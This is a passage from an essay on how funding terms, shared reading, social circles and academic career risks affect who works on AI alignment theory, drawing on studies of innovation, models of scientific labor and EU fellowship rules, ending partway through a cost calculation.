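In the life sciences, the link between an inventor's sex and the topic also weakened over time. Across the economy, the link barely changed between 1984 and 2014, although women's share of patent inventors rose from 5% to 13%. The life sciences may differ because science funders had begun to promote research on women's health. If so, a funder who names a neglected topic and pays for it can get some of the missing work from people already in the field.

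These comparisons don't show that background causes the difference, because investors might, for example, prefer to back women who pitch products for women. A better test comes from *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025), which compares Finnish students who took the same course at the same school in different years, some of whom happened to have classmates from richer families. Entrepreneurs who had studied with lower-income classmates were more likely to start a company in an industry that sells necessities, and earned no more or less as a result.

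The study found a very small effect. In the 2023 version, a large change in classmates' family income shifted entrepreneurs' choice of industry by less than 2% of the typical spread between industries that sell necessities and those that sell luxuries. Only entrepreneurs from better-off families responded. The result suggests that people can pick up a different view of what is worth making from their classmates, so a field could gain some variety by changing who its members meet.

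### From products to theorems

A researcher who has endometriosis knows things about the disease that her male colleagues don't. It is much less obvious what a bus driver's daughter would know about natural abstractions that a lawyer's son wouldn't. The best-documented way background shapes invention is through inventors' knowledge of what customers need, so it may hardly apply to alignment theory, which produces theorems rather than products.

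The historical study of American academics by Abramitzky and colleagues is a closer match, because it covers research itself. A father's occupation predicted his child's discipline. For example, architects' children were more likely to become professors of architecture, and lawyers' children professors of law. In six scientific fields, including mathematics, the study also counted papers that introduced a word new to science, as a rough sign of a new concept. Scientists whose fathers were at the 25th percentile of income published 17% more such papers than those whose fathers were at the 75th. The difference is small in absolute terms, at about one extra paper for every 20 scientists.

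Scientists from poorer families were more likely never to publish, but also more likely to be among the top 1% by number of publications. Their papers received fewer citations. Scientists from richer families were about 50% more likely to be nominated for a Nobel Prize, and the gap remained after the economists adjusted for publications and citations. So people from poorer families may take more risks with their research and get less recognition when those risks succeed. If so, a funder who relies on reputation would miss some of the best researchers from poorer families.

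These academics worked between 1900 and 1969, when someone from a poor family may have needed unusual boldness to become a professor. The people the system shut out may have been more conventional. If so, letting them in would have added less novelty than the 17% suggests.

A theorist's training probably affects their ideas more than their parents' income does. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* advises newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field lack, such as category theory, evolutionary biology or user interface design. Wentworth warns that people who know only programming, some machine learning and a popular rationalist blog shouldn't be surprised if someone else has already had their new idea.

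A rich and a poor computer science graduate from the same university may therefore differ less as theorists than a topologist and an ecologist who both grew up in professors' families. Money could still affect the mix of training if short grants mainly attract people too young to have learned a second field.

The only direct evidence on alignment researchers comes from a survey by AE Studio. Women in the survey were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of control rather than coexistence, or to think the work requires a background in fields such as computer science, mathematics or physics. They were also more likely to want the field to draw on other disciplines. But at most about a dozen of the 125 respondents were women, so a few different answers could change these results.

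### How a field can divide its work

The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community may want some members to work on an approach that everyone thinks is probably wrong, because each extra person working on the favoured approach adds less than the one before.

Suppose ten theorists can work on approach A or approach B. However many people join, A has at most a 50% chance of success and B at most 20%. One person achieves half of an approach's maximum, and each further person closes half of the remaining gap. With n people, the chances are

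A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)  B: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, different splits give these results:

| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one approach works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 57% |
| 6 | 4 | 59% |
| 0 | 10 | 20% |

If each of the ten theorists chooses the approach most likely to be right, they all choose A and the field does worse than it could. Kitcher noticed that ambition can help. Suppose everyone on a successful approach has an equal chance of getting the credit. With ten people on A, each has about a 5% chance, while someone who moves to B alone has a 10% chance. A second person also gains by moving, but a third doesn't, so the theorists settle at eight on A and two on B, which gets the field most of the way to the best split.

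The ten theorists in the example could be identical and still spread out if the rewards were right, so a narrow pool doesn't have to produce narrow research. But stipend grants may not provide those rewards. A theorist gets a grant by persuading evaluators that a plan is promising, and if all the evaluators prefer A, all ten applicants have a reason to propose A. Several funders with different tastes would reduce this problem.

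Kitcher's model also starts with a known list of approaches. In alignment theory, someone first has to think of an alternative approach, and ten people with the same training may never do so. This is the best reason to think that a varied pool of researchers matters more here than in a mature science.

Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, modeled how scientists learn from one another. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between an established treatment and a new one that might be slightly better, then shares the results with colleagues. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of bad luck can persuade the whole community to abandon the new treatment, and nobody tests it again to discover the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, some are likely to keep testing it for longer, so the community takes more time to agree but more often settles on the better treatment.

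Stubborn scientists can also protect a good idea for long enough to test it. But Zollman found that a community of stubborn people who rarely communicate can fail to settle on anything. In later simulations, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication helps only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when the community is small and the evidence is hard to read. Alignment theory seems to meet both conditions, but a theorist can't test a definition the way a doctor tests a treatment on a hundred patients, so it isn't clear what would count as a result in the model.

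### "Diversity trumps ability"

People often cite a 2004 theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page as a mathematical argument for variety. Page later wrote that the claim "diversity trumps ability" was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

The theorem is about a search for the best of a finite set of possible solutions. Let V(x) be the value of solution x, with a single best solution x*. A problem solver is a rule φ that starts from any solution x and returns one at least as good, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x). Applying the same rule again changes nothing. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Hong and Page then assume that

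1. every problem solver fails to reach x* from at least one starting point
2. at every solution other than x*, at least one problem solver can move somewhere else
3. one problem solver is better on average than all the others.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the best individuals at some group sizes, provided that both come from a large enough pool.

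In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that the theorem was false as stated. If two solutions have equal value, problem solvers can move back and forth between them without improving. Ruling out ties fixes the theorem, but Thompson argued that the corrected version is trivial.

She explains it with a die whose six faces stand for six problem solvers, of whom number 1 is the best. If you roll the die 50 times and form a group from the results, it almost certainly includes all six, and by the second assumption all six together always find x*. If you instead roll 10,000 times and pick the best 50 results, you almost certainly get 50 copies of number 1, who together can do no more than one of them. The "diverse" group wins because it contains everyone, including the best problem solver. A funder can't hire 50 copies of the same theorist, so the theorem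 doesn't help decide whom to fund.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation. Each problem solver searched 2,000 numbered positions for the highest value using three step lengths between 1 and 20, which allows 6,840 different problem solvers. Ten chosen at random did better as a group than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result. In the lists she printed, five of her ten best problem solvers used just two sets of step lengths in different orders, so they partly duplicated one another, which may be one reason the random group did better.

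But when she built groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group. If diversity had caused the random groups' success, more of it should have helped. Romaniega (2023) has since criticised both the theorem and an argument that the political theorist Hélène Landemore built on it.

### When a weaker searcher adds more

A more modest claim still holds, that a funder should care about what an extra person adds to the group. Suppose a field has 100 open problems and its best theorist can solve 50 of them. A second expert with the same training can also solve 50, but only 5 of those are problems the first can't solve. A newcomer from another field can solve only 20, but 10 of them are beyond the best theorist.

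If someone can solve *a* problems and the group can already solve a share *r* of them, that person adds *a*(1 − *r*). The second expert can solve 50 problems, 90% of which the group can already solve, and so adds 50 × 0.1 = 5. The newcomer can solve 20, half of which the group can already solve, and so adds 20 × 0.5 = 10. The newcomer adds twice as much to the field, although any test of individual ability would favour the expert.

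Slightly different numbers reverse the result. If the experts had only 70% of their problems in common, the second expert would add 15 new ones. If the newcomer could solve only 8 problems, half of them new, the second expert would again be the better choice. Different methods add nothing if they don't work. Someone also has to read through the newcomer's attempts, including the failures, to find the good ones.

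Nobody has measured how much alignment theorists' abilities overlap. Wentworth says people in the field disagree about almost everything, which might mean there is little overlap, but people can disagree fiercely while using the same tools. AE Studio's respondents generally didn't think current research covers the plausible approaches well. AE Studio says openly that it works on neglected approaches, but the respondents were answering a direct question. They also mostly weren't theorists asking for more theory, since they were more excited about testing models and studying their internal workings than about theoretical work.

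### Why short grants may favour quick results

A field can also lose ideas because grants affect which problems researchers choose. Suppose a theorist can spend 18 months on three quick problems, each certain to yield a result worth 1 point, or on one slow problem with a 40% chance of a result worth 10. With secure funding, the slow problem is the better choice because its expected value is 4 points, compared with 3 for the quick problems.

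Now suppose the money comes in six-month grants. A theorist with a new result has a 90% chance of renewal, and one without has a 50% chance. The expected value of the quick problems is now 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or about 2.7. The slow problem requires two renewals without a result, so the theorist has a 25% chance of finishing it, and its expected value falls to 1. The same person would sensibly switch to quick problems, whatever their age or family background.

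The best-known evidence that funding terms affect research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity. HHMI funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, tolerates early failure and reduces funding gradually if it doesn't renew. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder, pays for a specified project for three to five years, and renewal depends much more on the project's results.

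The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants. To make the groups more alike, the economists gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists. They then compared how each group's work changed over time.

HHMI funding appeared to raise the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work after adjusting for the papers' age. Their research moved further into new topics. You would expect more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks. Azoulay told MIT News that the researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

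HHMI tries to choose scientists who are about to do outstanding work, and if it succeeds, some of the gap would have appeared without its money. It also offers more money and prestige than a typical NIH grant, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the length of the funding. All of these scientists were already successful and ran their own laboratories, whereas an alignment theorist may be trying research for the first time. A five-year grant to a beginner could fund years of work that turns out to be a mistake.

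Even the less secure scientists in this study had grants of three to five years. Theorists on six-month stipends may feel much more pressure to produce something quickly, or less than in the example if funders are good at recognising progress on slow problems. Comparing the problems that the same theorists chose before and after they got secure jobs would help to show which is true, because it would hold their backgrounds constant.

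### When private money adds variety

Wealth can also protect unusual ideas. The single theorist with 20 months of runway could spend 18 of them on the slow problem without asking anyone. Someone who never needs a grant doesn't have to impress an evaluator at all. Charles Darwin lived on family money and worked on his theory for about twenty years before he published it. (We hear less about rich amateurs who spent twenty years on a theory that was wrong.)

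The study of phone apps suggests that this freedom from funders could matter. Apps from companies whose venture capitalists were all women had a share of female users 16 percentage points higher than apps from companies whose venture capitalists were all men. The corresponding gap for founders was 9 points. Only 6% of the start-ups had a female venture capital partner, so the estimate rests on roughly 100 companies. The gap could also exist because investors chose founders who already had such products in mind. That would still be relevant here, because grantmakers also choose whom to fund, and a varied set of applicants won't produce varied research if the grantmakers all like the same things.

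Self-funding widens the range of ideas by letting people work without a funder's approval, but narrows it by limiting that freedom to people who have money. Which effect is larger depends on whether funders or family backgrounds do more to make theorists alike. Nobody seems to have studied self-funded alignment researchers, so the evidence can't show which does.

Independent theorists may still be more varied than the staff of AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers for anything that might make the company look bad, and that people took this into account when deciding what to work on. Independents have no such reviewers. But the company's researchers can team up on experiments that no independent could afford, and those experiments may suggest ideas that nobody would have reached alone.

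### The same reading and the same friends

Shared reading and friendships may narrow the field's range of ideas more than money does. Many prominent researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first alignment institutes, with drawing them into the field. Wentworth wrote that many people would be surprised to meet a technical alignment researcher who hadn't read LessWrong's founding essays. These essays are free, so rich and poor graduates can enter the field with the same assumptions.

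Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers and funders often work in the same few buildings, and researchers date and live with one another. As a result, it argues, research gathers in a few clusters. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the grantmakers at the centre of this network.)

Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers. Some researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers were reinventing existing methods. Hendrycks may be wrong, and a subject can be popular because it works. The complaint about reinvention is stronger evidence of a narrow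 range of ideas, because it suggests that the newcomers didn't know about work outside their own circle.

Such a circle can stay closed when its members choose people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. In AE Studio's survey, some researchers described the field as insular and too heavily influenced by a few leading figures.

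Money and social circles are hard to separate completely, since it's expensive to live in the Bay Area and make friends there. But if money is the main cause of a narrow range of ideas, larger stipends should bring in new kinds of ideas. If shared reading is the main cause, larger stipends will mostly bring in more people who have read the same essays, including some who are poorer or have children. Wentworth considers it a promising sign when a newcomer thinks an existing strategy is obviously wrong for reasons that a typical LessWrong user wouldn't see. Such a newcomer is more likely to come from a mathematics or biology department where nobody has heard of the forum.

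Some isolation may even be useful, judging by Zollman's model. A theorist as isolated as Möhn was in Kagoshima might keep testing an idea that everyone in Berkeley had given up on, but only while they had money to live on.

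## Does the field lose mathematical talent this way?

Strong mathematicians usually have better outside options than other people who might take up alignment theory, and those options change over a career. In rough US figures, an adjunct, who teaches university courses on short contracts, might earn $4,000 a course, or $32,000 a year for eight courses. A postdoc, who holds a fixed-term research post after a doctorate, typically earns $60,000 to $80,000. A tenured professor at a research university often earns $120,000 to $200,000, in a job that is very hard to lose. Large trading firms commonly pay new quantitative researchers a base salary of $200,000 to $300,000 plus a bonus, and Anthropic's alignment jobs start at $350,000.

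In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional grants that its managers had blended from real applications. One paid $55,000 for a year to a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science who lived somewhere cheap. Another paid $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations, but the fund would have made that grant only under the lower bar it used before November 2022. A third paid $120,000 to a machine learning PhD with a new approach to interpretability.

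### Why a year away is hard to reverse

American mathematics departments mostly hire once a year, taking applications in the autumn for jobs that start the next autumn. A postdoc who begins a one-year grant in September has to apply for the next academic job by about November, with two or three months of alignment work to show. Anyone who misses that round will probably be out of academia for two years.

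Alignment work may not help a mathematician much when applying for academic jobs. Hiring committees want journal papers and letters from senior mathematicians who know the applicant's research, and a series of LessWrong posts provides neither. Papers can take a year or more to get through review, so the gap in a mathematician's publication record can last long after they return to the field. Some fellowships also limit the number of years since the doctorate, and years spent on alignment count towards that limit.

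Departments may become more flexible, but a postdoc applying this winter can't count on that. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which sets out the conclusions of 32 mathematicians, recommends that universities change their incentives because the relative merits of different kinds of mathematical work are shifting quickly.

To see how the stages differ, suppose each person below is offered a one-year grant of $85,000, and that a permanent academic job is worth $500,000 more to them over a career than their next-best option. The chances below are invented.

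| Current position and pay | Change in pay for the year | Chance of a permanent job, without and with the grant | Cost of the lower chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New PhD, trading offer of $250,000 | −$165,000 | Not seeking one | $0 | −$165,000 |
| New PhD, postdoc offer of $70,000 | +$15,000 | 30%, 15% | $75,000 | −$60,000 |
| Postdoc on $70,000 | +$15,000 | 40%, 30% | $50,000 | −$35,000 |
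| Adjunct on $32,000 | +$53,000 | 5%, 3% | $10,000 | +$43,000 |
| Tenured professor on $160,000 who resigns | −$75,000 | 100%, 40% | $300,000 | −$375,000 |
| The same professor on unpaid leave | −$75,000 | 100%, 100% | $0 | −$75,000 |

If a person's total is negative, the grant makes sense only if they are willing to give up at least that amount for a year of alignment theory. The adjunct gains even without caring about alignment, while the postdoc loses overall even though the grant pays more than the postdoc job.

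Wentworth suggests in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that many postgraduates and adjuncts could earn more as independents, and that may be true. But for someone still competing for a permanent job, the biggest drawback of going independent is the harm to their chances of getting one, which a comparison of pay leaves out.

The new PhD who turns down a trading firm gives up more money than anyone else without tenure, but can probably still get a similar offer a year later. The two who want academic jobs give up no money, but they may not be able to return to academia. A larger stipend would help with the lost income, but it would have to be very large to help with the risk of losing an academic career.

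Tenured professors can often avoid both. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in July 2026. He then took leave from the university to work on AI safety at OpenAI (Cohen, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, 2026). Less famous professors have sabbaticals, and Simons Foundation fellowships extend these from one term to a full academic year (*2026 Simons Fellows in Mathematics Announced*, 2026). A professor could spend that year on alignment and then return to the same job.

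Short grants probably deter more postdocs than professors or adjuncts. Some of the people who decline them will still find another way to work on alignment. Nichols (2026) reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* that Tsimerman thought the best place to work on safety was inside a machine learning laboratory.

Geoffrey Irving once thought much the same. He left DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for the UK's AISI and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls his old view "a bad take" because safety work inside AI companies tends to follow a fairly narrow set of strategies. If he is right, a mathematician who joins a laboratory may still not do the kind of theory that independents do.

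### What happened to the Olympiad contestants

The best evidence that mathematics loses able people comes from a study of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students attempt six hard problems worth 42 points in total. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 through records of doctorates, publications and citations.

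Teenagers' scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predicted their later research. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate and 4.3% more citations. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate from a top-ten department. If alignment theory depends on a few exceptional results, losing a handful of people with this kind of talent could matter more than losing many competent researchers.

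Contestants from poorer countries did less mathematics afterwards. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from rich countries with the same score in the same year, in a group where only about 22% earned one. Agarwal and Gaule report that they also published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations, but these figures are differences in logarithms, which overstate the percentage shortfall. The difference for papers is −0.337, and since e^−0.337 ≈ 0.71, the shortfall is about 29%. Medallists from these countries were no more likely to be found in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs.

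The economists also estimated how much mathematics this cost. They multiplied each group's share of contestants by its shortfall in papers, for low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries in turn:

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 ≈ 0.096.

If all the contestants had published at the same rate as those from rich countries, they would have produced about 10% more papers. This estimate leaves out people who never reached the contest. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists.

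The study shows that even extraordinary mathematical ability at 18 doesn't reliably lead to a research career, so a field that recruits among working mathematicians is choosing from a group already missing some of that talent. But the study doesn't show that a lack of money was the reason. Contestants from poorer countries may have had worse universities at home or needed a better-paid career. They may also have cared less about mathematics for its own sake, or trained harder for the contest, in which case their scores would overstate their ability. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't separate these explanations.

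They also compared countries rather than rich and poor families. At least part of the gap opened before the end of a doctorate, so a stipend grant would come too late to help someone who left mathematics at 19.

A $55,000 grant could still help someone who stayed in their home country, because it buys much more in Hanoi than in Berkeley and they wouldn't need a visa to work there. But Lightcone Commons warns that it probably can't pay anyone in India, which was a low-income country when these contestants competed. For a strong Indian mathematician, that restriction may matter more than the size or length of the grant.

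### Would acclaimed mathematicians do good alignment work?

Recruiting more mathematicians helps only if their ability carries over to alignment. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) doubted that it would. He argued that people with famous achievements tend to come from fields where it is quickly obvious whether a result is good, and that they may do worse where it isn't. They may also have chosen those fields because their talent would be easy to see there. He also thought that whatever ability alignment requires is rare, so most of them probably don't have it. He thought paying such people $5 million each wouldn't produce great work, because they wouldn't know where the real difficulties were and funders couldn't tell whether the work was good.

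He did concede that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading have a better chance than a random person, especially if they are still in their 20s. Apart from the remark about age, this describes many of the people short grants would turn away. A postdoc who has spent a year of evenings reading about alignment is already interested, without an offer of $5 million. The objection is a good argument against paying celebrities to work on alignment, but it doesn't show that losing the postdoc would do the field little harm.

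His point about feedback is harder to answer. Olympiad problems are about as unlike alignment theory as mathematics gets, since each has a known solution that contestants must find within a few hours. Olympiad scores did predict success in mathematical research, where feedback is slower, but mathematicians can still check each other's proofs. Alignment theorists often disagree about whether a theorem is about the right thing.

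Cryptographers may be better prepared for this. RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* introduces a new non-profit whose founders include Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs (a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why). For a long time, people designed codes, watched others break them, and patched them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined what it means for a code to be secure, then invented methods that met the definition under stated assumptions. They made a vague problem precise, which is close to what alignment needs. Nobody yet knows whether cryptographers can do the same for superintelligence.

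Yudkowsky had slightly more hope for promising large rewards for work that later turned out to be good. Funders wouldn't have to guess who will succeed, but researchers would need money to live on in the meantime. A 10% chance of $1 million after two years' work is worth $100,000 on average, but the single theorist with $30,000 in savings would run out of money after ten months. Unless an investor advanced the money, prizes would favour people with savings even more than short grants do.

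Yudkowsky's doubts go beyond recruitment. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), he said in an August 2026 debate with Irving that he expected aligning superintelligence to be roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, the field would probably fail even with the missing mathematicians, so losing them matters less than it seems.

### Do mathematicians peak young?

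G. H. Hardy called mathematics a young man's game in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). If he was right, the field might lose little mathematical talent through grants that favour the young.

The evidence for this is weak. *Age and Achievement in Mathematics* (Stern, 1978) found no clear relationship between mathematicians' ages and the amount or quality of their work. *Age and Scientific Performance* (Cole, 1979) followed people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1947 and 1950, and found that the quality of their work didn't decline over their careers. Both studies are old, and neither looked at anything like alignment theory. The Fields Medal probably makes mathematics seem more of a young person's field than it is, because people much over 40 can't win it.

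Yitang Zhang's career suggests that a field that dismisses mathematicians at 40 can miss their later discoveries, though a single case proves little. Zhang struggled to find an academic job after his doctorate and worked for a time at a Subway sandwich shop. He later became a university lecturer, and in 2013, in his late fifties, he proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million.

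Short grants could do harm even if mathematicians do peak early. Someone who finishes a doctorate at 28 may not have a permanent job until 34, and many people have children in those years. If the peak came at 32, short grants would be hardest on parents at the age when they did their best work.

### Working on alignment from a university

A mathematician can study alignment without leaving a university job if a funder will pay the university. The largest programme of this kind has been the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Its awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. It had about £27 million for just over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. That average isn't comparable with a stipend, since one award may pay several people.

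The Alignment Project's grant rules favour people with secure jobs. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires lead applicants to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, and recommends projects of 6 to 24 months. PhD students can usually take part but not lead. A postdoc with nine months left on a contract would struggle to lead a two-year project, and an adjunct on a single-term contract might not qualify at all. If the grantee moves to another university, the agreement ends. That is awkward for postdocs, who have to move to get a permanent job.

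The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three winning projects. Professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford lead two of them, and the third belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. These recipients may well be the best choices, but they wouldn't otherwise be living on six-month grants.

Independent researchers could apply to the programme, and the UK AI Security Institute said it would usually pair them with an organisation to manage the money. But the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their progress. If the organisation didn't advance the first month's pay, the single theorist would need $3,000 to get through that month, and the parent $7,500. The programme also doesn't pay for training, and the institute warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without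 evidence of relevant work, so an outsider would still need to get through months of unpaid preparation.

The programme is now closed. The UK AI Security Institute had said that a second round would open in summer 2026, but it now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year and expects to offer other academic grants. Canadian partners gave four related projects $165,000 each for one year. These projects draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

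New institutes may provide another way in. By September Tsimerman had announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in the San Francisco Bay Area and would be its scientific director. It plans to hold seminars and working groups, as a university department does, and its first full research semester starts in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. RESI, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, plans an active visitor programme and promises to protect junior researchers' credit and careers.

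A semester-long visit fits an academic career much better than a series of stipends, because the visitor keeps a job to go back to. Both institutes are in very expensive places, though, and a parent may not be able to move a family there for one term. Irving himself is returning to the Bay Area for family reasons, and left a job at AISI that he calls his favourite so far.

### What changes when AI can prove theorems

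In 2026 AI systems began to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid always have smooth solutions. According to *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026), OpenAI's announcement of a solution seems to have prompted a letter from 25 Fields medallists. They wrote that AI companies' goals conflicted with mathematics' main goal of conceptual understanding and insight. Pachter agreed, but thought mathematicians had neglected that goal too, by failing to look after their students and ideas.

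If AI can prove whatever a theorist can state, the field may need fewer people whose main strength is finding proofs. Cohen reports that Tsimerman, unsure about the future of mathematics, stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), a protest against an AI mathematics contest at Caltech, says that AI companies announce new results every week and harm the careers of people who were working on the same proofs.

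Worse prospects in mathematics would make alignment grants more attractive. If a permanent academic job were worth only $250,000 more than the alternative, the postdoc in the table would need to value a year of alignment theory at $10,000 instead of $35,000. Short grants might then attract more mathematicians even if funders kept the same terms.

RESI is relying on people who can choose and define problems. It plans to use AI to write and check proofs from the start, and argues that a new field can move quickly once the right people settle on the right questions. Tsimerman makes a similar case for MAISI. He told Be Giant that "we don't have the right ideas yet" for safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working on a problem before they know the answer.

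Both views can be right. Suppose a theorist spends 20% of their time choosing a problem and its definitions, 60% proving the theorem, and 20% working out what the result means for real AI systems. If AI cuts the proving time by 90%, the whole job takes 46% as long, so the theorist produces about twice as much. Choosing and defining the problem then takes 43% of the working time. Even if proofs became instant, output would rise only 2.5 times, and a theorist who is fast only at proofs would be of little use.

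An AI might prove that, under certain assumptions, the world has the short summaries that the natural abstraction hypothesis describes, and software could check every step. People would still have to find out whether those assumptions hold for a real AI system, and whether that system's summaries match what people mean by "a person coming to harm".

This makes the Olympiad findings a little less alarming for alignment. The contest measures how well people solve problems that others have set, and AI can now do much of that work. Nobody has measured whether the contestants who left mathematics were also good at choosing problems. People may not stay better than AI at choosing problems for long, since RESI also wants AI to help come up with ideas and test definitions.

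Access to strong AI models may become another advantage for people with money or institutional support. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to supply $2 million in AI credits to participants in the Caltech contest, and the Alignment Project can offer its grantees computing power and credits. A theorist living on savings has to use them to pay for AI as well as rent. If AI cost $1,000 a month, the single theorist's $30,000 would last seven and a half months instead of ten, and the parent's would last three and a half instead of four.

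## What would let more people do this work, and at what cost?

The European Union has paid researchers on fixed terms for thirty years, and it treats them much more like employees than alignment funders treat their grantees. A Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowship in Europe lasts 12 to 24 months, no longer than some stipend grants, but it comes with a salary, parental leave and extra money for researchers with families.

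Under the 2026 call, the EU pays €6,350 a month towards the fellow's salary (adjusted for living costs in each country), €710 towards the cost of moving, and another €660 if the fellow has a family, according to the European Research Executive Agency. The family allowance comes to €7,920 a year before tax, and a fellow who has a child partway through the fellowship can get it from then on. UKRO's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships Post-Award Factsheet* (2025) says the allowance is meant to reduce the obstacles that families create for researchers who want to move.

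The programme creates some of those obstacles itself. According to the European Commission's *Guide for Applicants* (2026), a fellow can't have spent more than 12 of the previous 36 months in the host country, so most have to move. The allowance also isn't closely tied to need, since a childless fellow with a rich spouse gets it too.

No alignment programme seems to advertise a supplement for parents. The LTFF's managers sometimes took an applicant's family into account, but a parent deciding whether to apply couldn't count on that. A published supplement might attract people who would never have asked for one.

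### A salary from a host

A salaried post removes a different barrier, the lack of benefits. According to the European Commission, the host university has to employ the fellow with sickness, parental and unemployment cover and a pension, and the EU helps pay for leave of more than 30 days. If the host can't offer a contract, it may exceptionally pay a fellowship with less cover, like the funding most independent alignment theorists live on, but the EU then halves its salary contribution.

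Independent researchers can also find host institutions. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions from the public, a board member of IGDORE, a research institute with no campus, explained that such institutes can manage a researcher's grant and sometimes formally employ them. Another commenter had calculated that employment in the United States cost more than self-employment, even before the institute's fee. An American theorist may therefore gain little except less paperwork, but a formal employer could be worth much more in a country where employees get generous parental leave.

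The EU pays hosts €650 a month for management and overheads, about 9% of what it pays for a fellow without a family. If a host charged an alignment funder 10% on top of a $100,000 stipend, $1 million would pay for 9.1 person-years instead of 10.

The EU is also trying to make these posts last longer through Choose Europe for Science, a scheme under which hosts recruit postdocs intending to employ them after the project ends (European Commission, *MSCA announce €1.25 billion to support cutting‑edge research*, 2025).

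A mathematician could use the fellowships for alignment now, because applicants may choose any research topic. They need a doctorate, a willing host and at most eight years of research experience since the doctorate. A mother can extend that limit by at least 18 months for each child, and a father by the leave he took. People who applied by the deadline of 9 September 2026 won't hear until February 2027 and can't start before April.

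### Part-time grants

Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellows can ask to work part-time for family reasons, or for professional ones such as another research project, as long as they spend at least half their working time on the fellowship.

Half-time grants would help people who can't give up a job, or who look after children for half the week. Two half-time grants of $50,000 a year would cost the same as one full-time grant of $100,000. A theorist who kept a half-time job might also keep an employer's health insurance and an easy way back to the old career. But the funder would have to assess twice as many people for the same amount of work, and some problems are hard to work on for only two and a half days a week.

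### What a family supplement has to buy

A funder with a fixed budget can't improve its terms without paying for less work. Suppose every grantee gets the LTFF's typical $100,000 a year, and the 30% who have dependants also receive a $25,000 supplement. The average cost becomes

0.7 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $125,000 = $107,500,

and $1 million buys about 9.3 person-years instead of 10.

If none of those parents would have taken the grant without the supplement, each has to contribute 25% more than the person who would otherwise have received the money. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the parents would replace the weakest applicants the funder was going to pay.

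Some of the parents would have accepted $100,000 anyway, however, and the supplement brings in nobody new when it goes to them. Let n be the share of all grantees who come only because of the supplement. To break even, each of them must contribute

q = 1 + 0.075/n

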